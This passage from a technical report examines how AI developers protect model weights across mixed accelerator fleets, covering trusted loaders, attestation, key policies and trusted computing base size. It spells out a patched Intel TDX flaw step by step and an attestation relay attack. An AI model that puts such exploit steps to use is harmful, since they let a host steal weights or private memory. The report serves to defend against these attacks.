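*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which also combines a TEE on the host with an unprotected GPU. VeriAttn only checks that the GPU has calculated correctly. It does not hide the weights or prompts from the GPU, and the paper describes confidentiality as "orthogonal to this work".

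### The designs compared

| Design | What must be trusted | Hardware changes | Prototype | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loader | loader, build server, accelerator, hypervisor and data centre | none | in development in June 2025 | none reported in the 2025 post |
| ITX | IPU, security chip, control chip on the board and the links between them | new circuits in the IPU and a security chip on the board | Graphcore development board | under 5% for training |
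| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | NPU and its firmware | none, but new firmware | Huawei Ascend 910A | generally under 0.1% for Llama models; up to 16% for a very small model |
| ccAI | confidential virtual machine, controller, accelerator and its firmware | a controller for each accelerator and a sealed case | Intel FPGA with five accelerators | 0.05–5.67%, with one first-token delay of 6.13% |

All the figures come from the designs' own developers, who used different models and workloads, so the table cannot rank the designs by speed.

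### Would one loader work for a mixed fleet?

A virtual accelerator seems well suited to a mixed fleet. If the loaders for TPUs and Trainium accepted the same requests, the rest of the inference server would not need chip-specific code, and engineers could improve it once for all platforms. However, Anthropic claims only that the loader is independent of the model's architecture, and making it independent of the chip as well would be harder.

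Each loader operates an accelerator, so its virtual machine needs the manufacturer's driver and supporting software. A fleet with NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD chips would need four versions of the loader. They could share the code that decrypts weights and checks signatures, but not the code that controls the chip. Some of the chip-control code may be closed-source, as much of NVIDIA's CUDA is, and the model owner would have to trust it without being able to review it.

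The ccAI prototype had the same limit. One controller design worked with all five accelerators, but the virtual machine still needed separate software from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame. Wang and colleagues also expect to update their own software when they add new accelerators.

Serving software often compiles programs on the server itself, but the loader would reject anything compiled on the untrusted side because it would have no signature. The build server would therefore have to compile every program in advance and sign a version for each type of chip, since a program compiled for a TPU does not run on Trainium. Engineers might review the source code once, but would also have to trust four compilers to translate it faithfully. Putting a compiler inside the loader would avoid the advance work but make the loader larger and harder to audit.

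For a developer that rents its chips, the most important difference may be who can implement each design. ITX and GuardAIn need the chip's manufacturer, and ccAI needs whoever installs the servers. A developer can write a trusted loader itself, provided the cloud provider gives the loader's virtual machine sole control of the accelerator. But the developer must trust the provider's hypervisor, which the other three designs treat as a possible attacker.

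## How can one key policy cover a mixed fleet?

A developer that writes a loader for each type of chip still has only one model to protect. Its key server may receive requests from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD machines, which each provide different evidence. The key policy is the set of rules for which of these machines may receive the key to the weights.

### How the risks combine

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the owner should care about the chance that any platform leaks. Suppose three platforms have a 1%, 2% and 5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. (These numbers are invented.) If the leaks are independent, the chance that all three platforms stay secure is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.922, which leaves a 7.8% chance of a leak. In general, if platform i leaks with probability p_i:

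P(weights leak) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Π means multiplying the terms for all the platforms together.

Most of the 7.8% total risk comes from the weakest platform. Halving that platform's risk lowers the total to 5.4%, and removing the weights from it lowers the total to 3.0%. Halving the strongest platform's risk, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the total only to 7.4%.

Real platforms are not independent, because they share a key server, a build server and staff, and often a make of processor. One fault can therefore expose several platforms at once. If the three individual risks are correct, this overlap makes the total lower than 7.8%, since a year in which two platforms leak counts only once. Some bounds hold however the leaks are related:

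largest p_i ≤ P(weights leak) ≤ sum of all p_i (or 1, if the sum is larger)

Here the total must lie between 5% and 8%. It would be 5% if the two stronger platforms leaked only in years when the weakest did, and 8% if no two platforms leaked in the same year.

The lower bound is less reassuring than it looks because people who estimate a chip's risk tend to leave out the components it shares with other chips. Suppose the 1%, 2% and 5% cover only platform-specific faults, and the shared key server adds a 3% risk of its own. The total risk is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.922, or 10.6%. Adding the 3% to each platform's risk before using the formula would give 16.1%, which is too high because it counts the key server three times. An owner should list shared components separately and count each one once.

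### What the key server has to compare

Each manufacturer has its own attestation report format, certificate chain and way of announcing that a certificate or firmware version is no longer trusted. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a technical report from the Greek security company CENSUS, shows how much work is involved with only two manufacturers. To check an Intel TDX report, the verifier follows certificates to Intel's root certificate and fetches revocation lists and the current status of the processor's firmware from an Intel service. An NVIDIA GPU's measurements go to a separate NVIDIA service, which returns a signed token in another format.

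Amazon's Nitro Enclaves add a third set of measurements and certificates. Google's internal TPU machines give other servers only a token from Google's scheduler, without the underlying report.

The same loader can produce different measurements even on one make of processor. Intel publishes a design guide for the firmware that starts a TDX virtual machine, but CENSUS notes that cloud providers may implement it differently. An owner that runs the same loader on Intel processors in two clouds may therefore need two sets of reference values.

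The reports also differ in what counts as a secure machine. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* divides confidential computing products into software-attested and hardware-attested ones, according to their root of trust. Both can produce a valid signature, but they don't protect against the same attackers. Reports can also omit important information, such as whether a GPU is ready for work. NVIDIA's GPUs accept no work until software marks them as ready, but CENSUS found that the GPU's attestation report does not show this state, so software on the server has to check it separately.

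### A list of 120 machines

Consider an illustrative fleet with four types of accelerator, three approved firmware versions for each, two kinds of processor TEE and five approved software images. If every combination can occur, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120. (Real fleets have gaps, since some accelerators come with only one kind of host.) Every update changes the list:

| Event | Allowed combinations |
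|---|---|
| Normal operation | 120 |
| New firmware for one accelerator type, with its old versions still allowed | 130 |
| The same, plus a sixth software image | 156 |
| From normal operation, urgent removal of one software image | 96 |
| From normal operation, urgent removal of one kind of processor TEE | 60 |

The owner could instead keep separate lists of the 12 firmware versions, two processor TEEs and five images. That makes only 19 entries, and an urgent revocation usually means deleting one of them. But the key server would then accept all 120 combinations, including some that nobody has tested. Some combinations fail. For example, when CENSUS installed version 565 of NVIDIA's driver instead of version 550, which the deployment guide specified, the virtual machine's operating system crashed. The sensible compromise is probably to keep a list for each component and add a short list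 of forbidden pairs.

In a rolling update, engineers replace the software on a few servers at a time, so old and new versions run side by side for days or weeks. Every old version that remains approved gives an attacker who controls a host another program to search for flaws. Servers need the key only when they load the weights, so the owner can delete the old version's entry in the key policy once the new version works, even if many servers are still running the old one. Any server that restarts must then run the new version. But the owner can't return to the old version without approving it again.

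Revoking a loader urgently is harder. Apple gives researchers access to the software of Private Cloud Compute and pays them for finding flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a $150,000 award for a path traversal flaw in the service, which can let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. When someone finds such a flaw in a loader, deleting the loader's hash stops the key server from releasing the key to more copies of it, but doesn't affect servers that have already loaded the weights. The owner has to restart those servers with repaired software or, if no repair exists yet, either switch them off or accept the risk.

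Revocation also fails if a server can recover the key on its own. CENSUS compares two ways to unlock an encrypted disk. A server can fetch the key from an outside key server each time it starts, or it can seal the key with a virtual TPM, which releases the key whenever the machine has the right measurements. Sealing keeps the server working when the network fails, but nobody can revoke the key from outside. For valuable weights on a fleet that changes every week, the outside key server is the better choice.

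With that choice, the policy still has to specify what the key server does when it can't get an up-to-date revocation list from one of the several manufacturers. If it releases keys anyway, an attacker who blocks the connection can hide a revocation. If it refuses, an outage at one manufacturer stops every server with that manufacturer's chips from starting. Accepting a list that is at most, say, a day old limits both problems, although an attacker then has up to a day to use a revoked version.

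### Two valid reports, two different machines

A server with a confidential processor and a confidential GPU produces at least two reports, and a larger server produces more. With NVIDIA's Hopper generation, a virtual machine that uses eight GPUs and the four switches between them has 13 parts to attest. The key server must verify that all the reports come from the same server.

Suppose an attacker controls two servers. Server A has an approved virtual machine, but its GPU is in developer mode, with the protections off. Server B has a sound GPU. The attacker collects the processor's report from A, forwards the request for a GPU report to B, and sends both reports to the key server. Both have valid signatures and contain the right random number, but that number shows only that a report is recent. A key server that checks the two reports separately would release the key to A, and the weights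 could reach the unprotected GPU.

Joint attestation ties the processor's and GPU's reports together. For example, the loader in the virtual machine can request the GPU's report over its own encrypted session with that GPU, then put a hash of the report into a field that the processor signs. TDX leaves 64 bytes free for this kind of use. The key server checks that the processor's signature is valid, that the loader is approved, and that the hash matches the GPU's report. The server has to trust that the loader requested the report from the GPU it will use, which is reasonable because the processor has measured the loader.

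The two reports also cover different software. According to CENSUS, the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver, which runs in the virtual machine, loads that firmware and sets up the encrypted session. A malicious driver could interfere with the session while the GPU's report remained valid. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, for instance by measuring the disk that stores it.

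### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried all this in April 2025 on servers that Google Cloud offered to selected customers before general release. They had Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Intel's attestation service was supposed to check the virtual machine and the GPU together and return one result, but it did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. The team linked the two reports by hand:

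1. The client (in a real deployment, this could be the key server) sends a random number to a small program in the virtual machine. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and requests a TDX report that contains the random number and a hash of the certificate.
2. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the random number and the hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and checks that the other end uses the same certificate.
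4. The program checks that the GPU's confidential mode is on, that developer mode is off and that the GPU is ready. It then attests the GPU and returns NVIDIA's token.
5. The client checks the token against its own policy and sends its work over the same connection.

The certificate links the TDX report to the GPU's token. The TDX report establishes who holds the certificate's private key, and the token arrives over a connection that only the holder of that key could have set up. The weak point is the program in the virtual machine. It chooses the random number for the GPU's report, so the client relies on it to reject an old report. If the client does not compare the program's measurement with a reference value, an attacker could substitute a program that forwards a token from another machine's GPU.

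The basic attestation of both chips worked as expected, but CENSUS could not check all of the measured software against its source code. It rebuilt the enclave that signs TDX reports from Intel's source code and got a matching hash. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from one another, because Intel provided no reproducible build. Google supplied a tool to verify the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware, but not the firmware's source code. An owner could therefore confirm that the module and firmware were the approved ones, but could not find out exactly what they did.

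CENSUS also warns against trusting an attestation service's result without checking it. Intel's service reads a TDX report and returns a signed token that summarises it. A client that doesn't compare the token with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. During testing, the team found a bug that made this a practical risk and reported it to Intel.

These results describe early hardware access, and Google has since released more features. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Intel's service could now verify Google's Confidential Space, an environment for sharing sensitive data, before customers release keys to it. It also announced general availability of Hopper GPUs in Confidential Space. It presents these as separate features, so it does not establish that a single check now covers both the processor and the GPU. A better verification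 service would also not solve the problem of the missing source code.

### Apple's move to Google Cloud

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-documented case of one policy covering very different machines. Apple launched the service in 2024 on servers with its own chips in its own data centres. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on 8 June that Apple had extended it to NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud. The older servers remain in use, so an iPhone may now send requests to either type of server.

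Apple's security teams give their own account in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. They say that five requirements stayed exactly the same:

- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical controls protect the data, not just company policy.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no special way into a running machine.
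- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the system as a whole.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the machines run the published software.

The list of companies behind those promises grew:

| | Original servers | Servers on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Apple | Google |
| Processor | Apple | Intel, with TDX |
| Accelerator | Apple | NVIDIA Blackwell GPU |
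| Security chip for the host | Apple | Google's Titan |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

An Apple device checks a server before sending it a request. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a trade report on a talk by Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, reports that each server presents an attestation. The device can compare the measurements in the attestation with a public log of Apple's software. The device does much the same job as a key server, except that it releases one person's request instead of a model's key.

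On Google Cloud, the attestation covers the host as well as the virtual machine. This is unusual, because confidential virtual machines are meant to remove the need to trust the host. One reason Apple gives is that an attacker who controls the host is well placed to carry out side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from effects such as timing. Apple therefore treats everything from the firmware to the applications as part of the trusted computing base and wants it open to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Google and Apple built open-source host software for this purpose.

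Apple's tamper-evident record of the machines at Google would also be useful in a model owner's key policy. A valid report from Intel or NVIDIA shows that a chip is genuine, but an attacker can buy genuine chips. A key server that also checks the chip's identity against a list of known machines would refuse a server the attacker set up elsewhere. Apple does not say whether its devices consult the record themselves.

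Several measures inside the server limit the damage from a flaw in its software. A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request, and the software that runs the model restarts often to remove intruders. The attested keys stay in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A trusted loader is based on similar reasoning, but it also keeps the weights away from the code that handles requests. Apple's description covers users' data, not weights. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google built the models together, so hiding the weights from Google may not have been a goal.

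Apple still decides which software its devices accept, but users now also depend on Google's, Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware. Converge Digest therefore goes too far in concluding that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud". The evidence so far comes mostly from the companies involved. Apple has promised to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live machines, which would let outsiders test the companies' claims. An Apple support page also lists an independent audit of the controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, but does not state whether the audit covers the machines at Google.

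### One standard for every machine

Apple chose the strictest kind of policy, in which every machine has to meet the same standard. Krstić emphasised that Apple refused to lower its requirements for the move. This policy is easy to explain and audit, and it excludes the weak platforms that account for most of the combined risk. In the invented example, excluding the 5% platform would cut the combined risk from 7.8% to 3.0%.

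A strict standard reduces the capacity a company can use. If the standard requires the accelerator to sign its own report and block the host from its memory, today's rented TPUs fail. TechRadar reports that, according to Google's own documentation, TPUs cannot currently be attached to confidential virtual machines. There is no public evidence that Trainium would pass either. A company that serves much of its traffic from those chips can't simply stop using them, so it will be tempted to lower the standard until they pass. The policy is then uniform but weak, and the NVIDIA servers no longer have to use the protections they have. Apple could hold to its standard partly because it could choose the hardware for a new part of its service, and because Google was willing to build host software with it.

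### Tiers

A developer with an existing mixed fleet can sort its platforms into tiers and keep its most valuable models off the weaker ones. With the same invented numbers, a top model that runs only on the two stronger platforms has a 3.0% risk, while an older model that runs everywhere has a 7.8% risk. The developer keeps all its capacity but can't move work as freely. If demand for the top model exceeds what the stronger platforms can serve, the developer has to turn customers away or grant an exception, and even one exception copies the weights onto a platform that the policy was meant to exclude.

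Krstić's talk offers a possible scale. Apple's Level 0 covers ordinary cloud services that rely on company policy. Level 1 requires closed, auditable environments with measured boot and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds transparency that outsiders can verify, anonymous access, and protection against targeting individual users. Level 3 adds defences against side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain. A model owner would have to adapt this scale. Anonymous access doesn't stop weight theft, and the scale as reported doesn't separately require keeping a model secret from the company that runs the server.

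Tiers work only if stealing a model from the lower tier doesn't expose one in the upper tier. A developer might put a customer-service version of its best general model in the lower tier because it considers that version less valuable. If fine-tuning changed only a small part of the weights, a thief who stole that version would have most of the best model. A model's tier should therefore depend on the most valuable model that a thief could reconstruct from it. Each tier also needs its own keys, so that a server in the lower tier never receives a key that decrypts a model in the upper one.

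### A common language for evidence

Another approach is to translate every platform's evidence into the same set of statements and write the policy in terms of those. RATS, the internet standard for remote attestation, names the roles involved, and Google Cloud's documentation uses those names. The attester is the machine that supplies evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party, such as a key server, acts on the result. Google follows what the standard calls the passport model, in which the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to the relying party, which does not need to see the original evidence.

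With this arrangement, the key server no longer has to understand every manufacturer's format. An adapter for each platform does the translation, and the policy might consist of a few statements like these:

| Statement in the policy | Intel TDX with an NVIDIA GPU | Amazon host with Trainium | Rented TPU (before TPU 8tx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved loader is running | processor's signed report | Nitro's signed report | no confidential virtual machine; at most a virtual TPM |
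| The accelerator runs approved firmware | GPU's signed report | Amazon's assurance | Google's assurance |
| The host cannot read the accelerator's memory | GPU's signed report that the mode is on | no public evidence | no public evidence |

A common language makes the policy shorter and easier to update, since a new firmware version changes one adapter instead of dozens of combinations. But the chips still differ, and an adapter may hide the differences in the table. If it reports "accelerator protected: yes" for both an NVIDIA GPU and Google's hardened TPU platform, the key server can no longer distinguish a signed report from a company's assurance. Each statement should therefore record who vouches for it.

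Some companies offer to act as the common verifier. DigiCert (2026), which issues certificates for websites, announced an independent attestation service with Google Cloud in June. It advertised "a common root of trust across distributed cloud environments", but for now the announcement covers only machines in Google Cloud. An outside verifier makes it harder for a cloud provider to approve its own machines dishonestly, but it can only check the evidence that the hardware produces. Where the hardware produces none, the verifier's signature rests only on the provider's assurance.

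Combining a common language with tiers seems the most practical choice for a company that already depends on several kinds of chip. The owner would write each tier's requirements as statements in the common language, and the key server would place a machine in a tier according to which statements its evidence supports. A platform could then move up a tier when its manufacturer added better attestation, without a new policy.

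### Weight Custody Manifest

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes Weight Custody Manifest, an attempt at such a portable policy that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published in September 2026. OPAQUE designed it for a model owner whose customers want to run the model on their own infrastructure, where a contract alone can't stop them from copying the weights. The owner signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them.

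The exchange resembles the one described earlier for a single server, with OPAQUE's key broker acting as the key server. The processor's attestation, and the GPU's if the owner requires one, ties together a single-use challenge from the broker, the measurement of the program that will run the model, and a one-time key for that launch. The owner can withdraw access later, but this does not recover copies of the weights already made.

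OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If so, one set of rules has worked with two makes of processor and two cloud providers, which is part of what a mixed fleet needs. The company also says that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is evidence that the build is reproducible, but it does not test whether the protocol is secure.

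Outsiders can check much less than this. The public demonstration runs the key broker and the model's program together in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 checks in four levels, which test the protocol's logic against artificial root certificates. None of them cryptographically verifies GPU reports, so software with a broken GPU check could pass all 91. Help Net Security points out that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine the owner plans to use. OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature also can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip.

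OPAQUE's hardware list includes no TPU, Trainium or AMD accelerator. An owner could write a manifest that requires a signed report from every accelerator, but servers whose accelerators cannot produce one would never receive the key.

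## How much code and how many organisations must be trusted?

Even the strictest key policy releases the key to software that may have flaws. The trusted computing base (TCB) includes that software and the systems that decide which machines to approve.

The US Department of Defense defined the trusted computing base (TCB) in its criteria for evaluating secure computers. The core of the TCB is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use protected data. As *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) explains, the monitor must resist tampering, be impossible to bypass, and be small enough to check completely. AI servers are far from meeting the last requirement.

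### The layers of a protected server

NVIDIA lists ten components of a protected inference server, from the processor to the network address that accepts requests. The list includes the host operating system and the software that launches the virtual machine, but NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats both as untrusted. The list omits the build system, which also belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB).

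The lowest layers are the hardest to inspect. Processor and accelerator designs are mostly secret, as is microcode, the processor's built-in low-level code. Intel's confidential virtual machines also depend on the TDX module, which isolates them from the host. The module's source code, about 2 megabytes, is public. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code grew by 34,862 lines between versions 1.0 and 1.5. The new code lets operators move a running virtual machine to another server and run virtual machines inside one another. A separate component, MCHECK, verifies the platform's configuration. The researchers could not review it, and call it "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

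Arm processors have a comparable layer. *CCX* (2026) reports that one version of Arm's trusted firmware has about 593,000 lines of code, including 143,000 in a cryptography library.

The guest operating system, which runs inside the virtual machine, is the largest layer with a reliable count of its lines of code. Kuvaiskii (2024) found that the kernel (the core of the operating system) in Ubuntu 22.04 has about 2.05 million lines of compiled code. The accelerator's driver, the compute libraries and the inference engine, such as vLLM, sit above it. Outsiders can count the lines in NVIDIA's kernel driver, but not in its GPU firmware or most of CUDA.

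The code a program depends on, including its build tools, can be larger than the program itself. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) describes a system for running Haskell programs in a TEE on small Arm chips. The system has 4,548 lines of its own code, but relies on a runtime system of 8,644 lines and a library of up to 13,258. Its TCB also includes a compiler, linker, assembler and C library.

### Three designs on the same list

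The table compares an ordinary rented server, a confidential virtual machine that contains the whole inference server, and a small trusted loader. It assumes that the loader has its own confidential virtual machine and a protected accelerator. (Anthropic's 2025 plan would have kept the hypervisor in the TCB.)

| Layer | Size or availability of code | Ordinary server | Whole confidential VM | Small loader |
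|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and microcode | closed | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Processor's TEE firmware | TDX module: about 2 MB of source; MCHECK: closed | not used | trusted | trusted |
| Host firmware | often closed | trusted | out | out |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Linux kernel: about 2 million lines | trusted | out | out |
| Accelerator and its firmware | mostly closed | trusted | trusted | trusted |
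| Virtual firmware | Google's is closed | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Guest operating system | Ubuntu kernel: 2.05 million lines | trusted | trusted | trusted, but can be much smaller |
| Accelerator driver | NVIDIA's kernel driver: public | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Compute libraries | CUDA: mostly closed | trusted | trusted | the parts that the loader needs |
| Inference engine | vLLM and SGLang: public | trusted | trusted | mostly out; signed accelerator programs stay |
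| Verifier | varies | not used | trusted | trusted |
| Key server | varies | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Build system | varies | trusted | trusted | trusted, with more to do |

A whole confidential virtual machine removes the host's software from the TCB but keeps everything the model owner installs. That includes the container software Docker and libraries such as PyTorch, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as possible sources of flaws. A loader removes much more, including the code that handles customers' requests and groups them for processing.

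### What leaves the TCB and what only moves

When the hypervisor is removed from the TCB, something else has to isolate the virtual machines. On Intel processors, the TDX module does this. Similarly, CCX runs programs written for SGX, Intel's older TEE, on Arm by having the firmware do work that Intel does in microcode. The 4,462 added lines make up less than 1% of the firmware, but they run with the machine's highest privileges.

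With a loader, most of the inference engine no longer has to be trusted. The loader also shifts work to the build system, which has to compile and sign the programs that run on the accelerator.

The guest kernel shrinks only if someone replaces it or strips it down. A loader on standard Ubuntu would keep all two million lines, and *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) notes that Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also include an entire Linux kernel. *Gramine-TDX* (2024) describes a replacement kernel with a binary about 50 times smaller than a typical Linux kernel's. On it, programs that used the processor or memory heavily had 1 to 25% overhead. To support a loader, such a kernel would also have to run the accelerator manufacturer's driver.

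A TEE can also protect a single process instead of a virtual machine, as SGX does. The process needs only a small library in place of the operating system. However, Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use for complex workloads, which helps explain why designers accept its larger TCB.

### Organisations are a separate count

A loader can remove millions of lines of code without removing a single organisation. Take a server on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. With a whole confidential virtual machine, the model owner has to trust these parties:

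- Intel, for the processor, its firmware and the certificates behind its attestation.
- NVIDIA, for the GPU, its closed software, its certificates and its reference values.
- Google, for the virtual firmware and the building where the server stands.
- The suppliers of the guest operating system, the libraries and the build tools.
- The model owner's own engineers and administrators.

If the owner accepts a verdict from an outside attestation service, the owner must also trust the service's operator. Replacing the virtual machine's contents with a small loader reduces the number of organisations the owner must trust only if it removes all the remaining components from at least one supplier.

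The risk depends on which organisations could steal the weights on their own, so trusting fewer organisations is not necessarily safer. On a Trainium server, for example, Amazon alone could undermine every layer. Adding a company that could steal the weights alone increases the risk, but requiring a second company's approval alongside the first's reduces it, as with Apple's rule that critical components need two independent roots of trust.

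Removing the cloud operator's software from the TCB is most valuable when the operator's security is poor. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mainly newer companies that rent out GPUs. On some clusters they could break out of a virtual machine or read other customers' data, including on servers handling public inference traffic. In one case, using two customer accounts they controlled, they combined several weaknesses to run code from one account on the other's machines. They used only publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes. They report that leading AI developers respond by renting whole machines without the provider's virtualisation and generally limiting the provider to read-only access.

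### The audit cost of a mixed fleet

Each type of accelerator needs its own driver, compute libraries and attestation code. Suppose the platforms share S lines of trusted code, and platform i needs another P_i lines. The total code to audit is then

S + ΣP_i

where Σ means adding up the platform-specific parts. The example below uses invented sizes. The shared part contains the loader's own code and a small kernel. An auditor reviews 1,000 lines a day.

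Suppose the shared part is updated twice a year, with 10% of its lines changing each time, and each platform part is updated four times a year, with 5% changing each time. Also assume that for every changed line, the auditor reads two unchanged lines for context.

| Part | Lines | First audit (person-days) | Re-auditing per year (person-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, S | 50,000 | 50 | 30 |
| NVIDIA | 300,000 | 300 | 180 |
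| Google TPU | 100,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Amazon Trainium | 150,000 | 150 | 90 |
| AMD | 250,000 | 250 | 150 |
| Total | 850,000 | 850 | 510 |

Auditing only the NVIDIA platform would take 350 days at first and 210 days a year after that. Supporting all four platforms would more than double both figures. Four loaders with no shared code would total a million lines, so sharing code reduces the total by only 15%. Most of the audit work is in drivers and libraries that the model owner did not write, and a better-designed loader does little to shrink them.

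Ubuntu's kernel alone would take about 2,050 person-days to review at this speed. NCC Group's whole review of Google's Private AI Compute took 100 person-days, enough to review 100,000 lines at the same speed. A real audit of the 850,000 lines would probably take less time than this speed implies, but only because much of the code would be closed and the owner could not review it.

Auditing updates before installing them also delays security fixes. In the example, each NVIDIA update takes 45 person-days to audit, or nine working days for a team of five. If the update fixes a flaw that NVIDIA has just disclosed, attackers have those nine days to exploit it. Nanos and colleagues recommend joining NVIDIA's programme for early notice of flaws, which would let an owner start the audit before the public announcement. Otherwise, the owner can install the update first and finish the audit later,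 accepting the risk that the new code has other flaws.

### Is a smaller TCB safer?

The usual argument for trusting less code is that more code contains more mistakes. A small program is also easier to review completely and tends to change less often. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) adds that certifying a large code base is impractical for technical and economic reasons. The smallest hypervisor it measured, Bao, has about 8,400 lines of code.

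The TDX module shows that careful design and repeated reviews don't eliminate flaws. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud confirmed ten vulnerabilities when they reviewed TDX 1.0 before its release. Intel and Microsoft list at least six from their joint review of version 1.5. Google then reviewed version 1.5 with Intel in 2025 and found five more. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements from that review.

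One of the five let a malicious host take over a confidential virtual machine completely. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the attack:

1. The host starts to import a virtual machine that is moving from another server, then interrupts the import.
2. It asks the TDX module to set up the same machine as a new one, with debugging switched on and another setting deliberately invalid.
3. The module rejects the request because of the invalid setting, but leaves debugging switched on.
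4. The host resumes the import. The module does not check the debugging setting again, so the host can read the machine's private memory.

The flaw let the host copy any model weights the machine held, but only if the machine allowed migration. Intel has repaired it, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used it against Google's customers. The flaw supports the case for a small trusted computing base (TCB), since it came from an optional feature that made the module larger. But an attacker needed only a few steps in the wrong order, and counting lines of code would not reveal that weakness.

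Line counts can also mislead because an operating system's source code includes support for many machines and features, most of which the compiler leaves out. The full count therefore overstates how much code runs. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) reports that on Sancus, a TEE for small devices, one application's trusted code was 92.9% smaller when measured in lines but only 56.4% smaller as a binary.

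The risk also depends on whether attackers can reach the code. A thousand lines that process the host's messages can be more dangerous than a hundred thousand that the host can't reach. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) pointed out that Linux receives many kinds of input from the hypervisor, and that its programmers did not write the surrounding code to withstand malicious input. One bug in that code may let the host read or write the guest kernel's memory.

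Counts of known flaws are no better as a measure, because they also depend on how hard people look. Intel (2026), a competitor of AMD, advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025. That could mean worse code, a more thorough search or more open reporting.

Code size is still a useful guide when a reduction removes code that attackers can reach or makes a complete review practical. Cutting 10,000 lines of unused drivers probably helps less than switching off migration.

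### How AI changes the search for flaws

AI systems have made the first pass of a code review much less work. In the 2025 TDX review, Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to search for Spectre gadgets, which are code patterns that an attacker can exploit when a processor predicts which instructions come next and briefly reads memory it should not. The search covered 97 of the TDX module's functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports.

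The researchers then spent about three days removing duplicates and false alarms, which left 16 gadgets. Nine already had protections and two could not be exploited on current hardware. The other five were new, and Intel assigned them three CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Gemini was less reliable on memory errors. It sometimes overlooked a safety check on the line before the supposed flaw, and separating the real flaws from the false reports took people a lot of time.

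Newer models have since gone further. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in Caliptra, the root of trust that Google uses in its chips, and in two similar projects. The agents receive a description of what each project must protect. Some search individual files, one tries to refute the findings, and another writes tests to trigger the flaws in unmodified code.

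To measure what the agents miss, the researchers ran them on an older version of Caliptra's core firmware with 34 known flaws in 37,000 lines. Developers had fixed all 34 after the models' training data ended. The agents found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, which found all five flaws that had CVEs.

Across all the projects, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown flaws, but 37 of these came from repeated scans of the same code and may include duplicates. A finding could also count without a demonstrated attack if the code lacked a required safeguard. When at least two maintainers assessed the same finding in Caliptra's runtime firmware, they agreed only 51% of the time before the researchers settled the disputes.

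Scanning that firmware's 12,500 lines cost between $7.62 and $180.03, depending on the model. At the highest rate, scanning the 850,000 lines in the earlier example would cost about $12,000, and scanning Ubuntu's kernel about $29,500. But a single scan with no findings would be weak evidence that the code has no flaws. In five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. The reviewing agents also wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 known flaws that the searching agents had found with that model.

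People still have to guide the agents and check their work. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using agents to look for vulnerabilities in commercial firmware for small devices. When the researchers simply asked for vulnerabilities, the agents mostly guessed. They did better when they could compare the firmware with related open-source code and had a process for validating their findings. The comparison with open-source code also suggests that attackers can find vulnerabilities in closed firmware.

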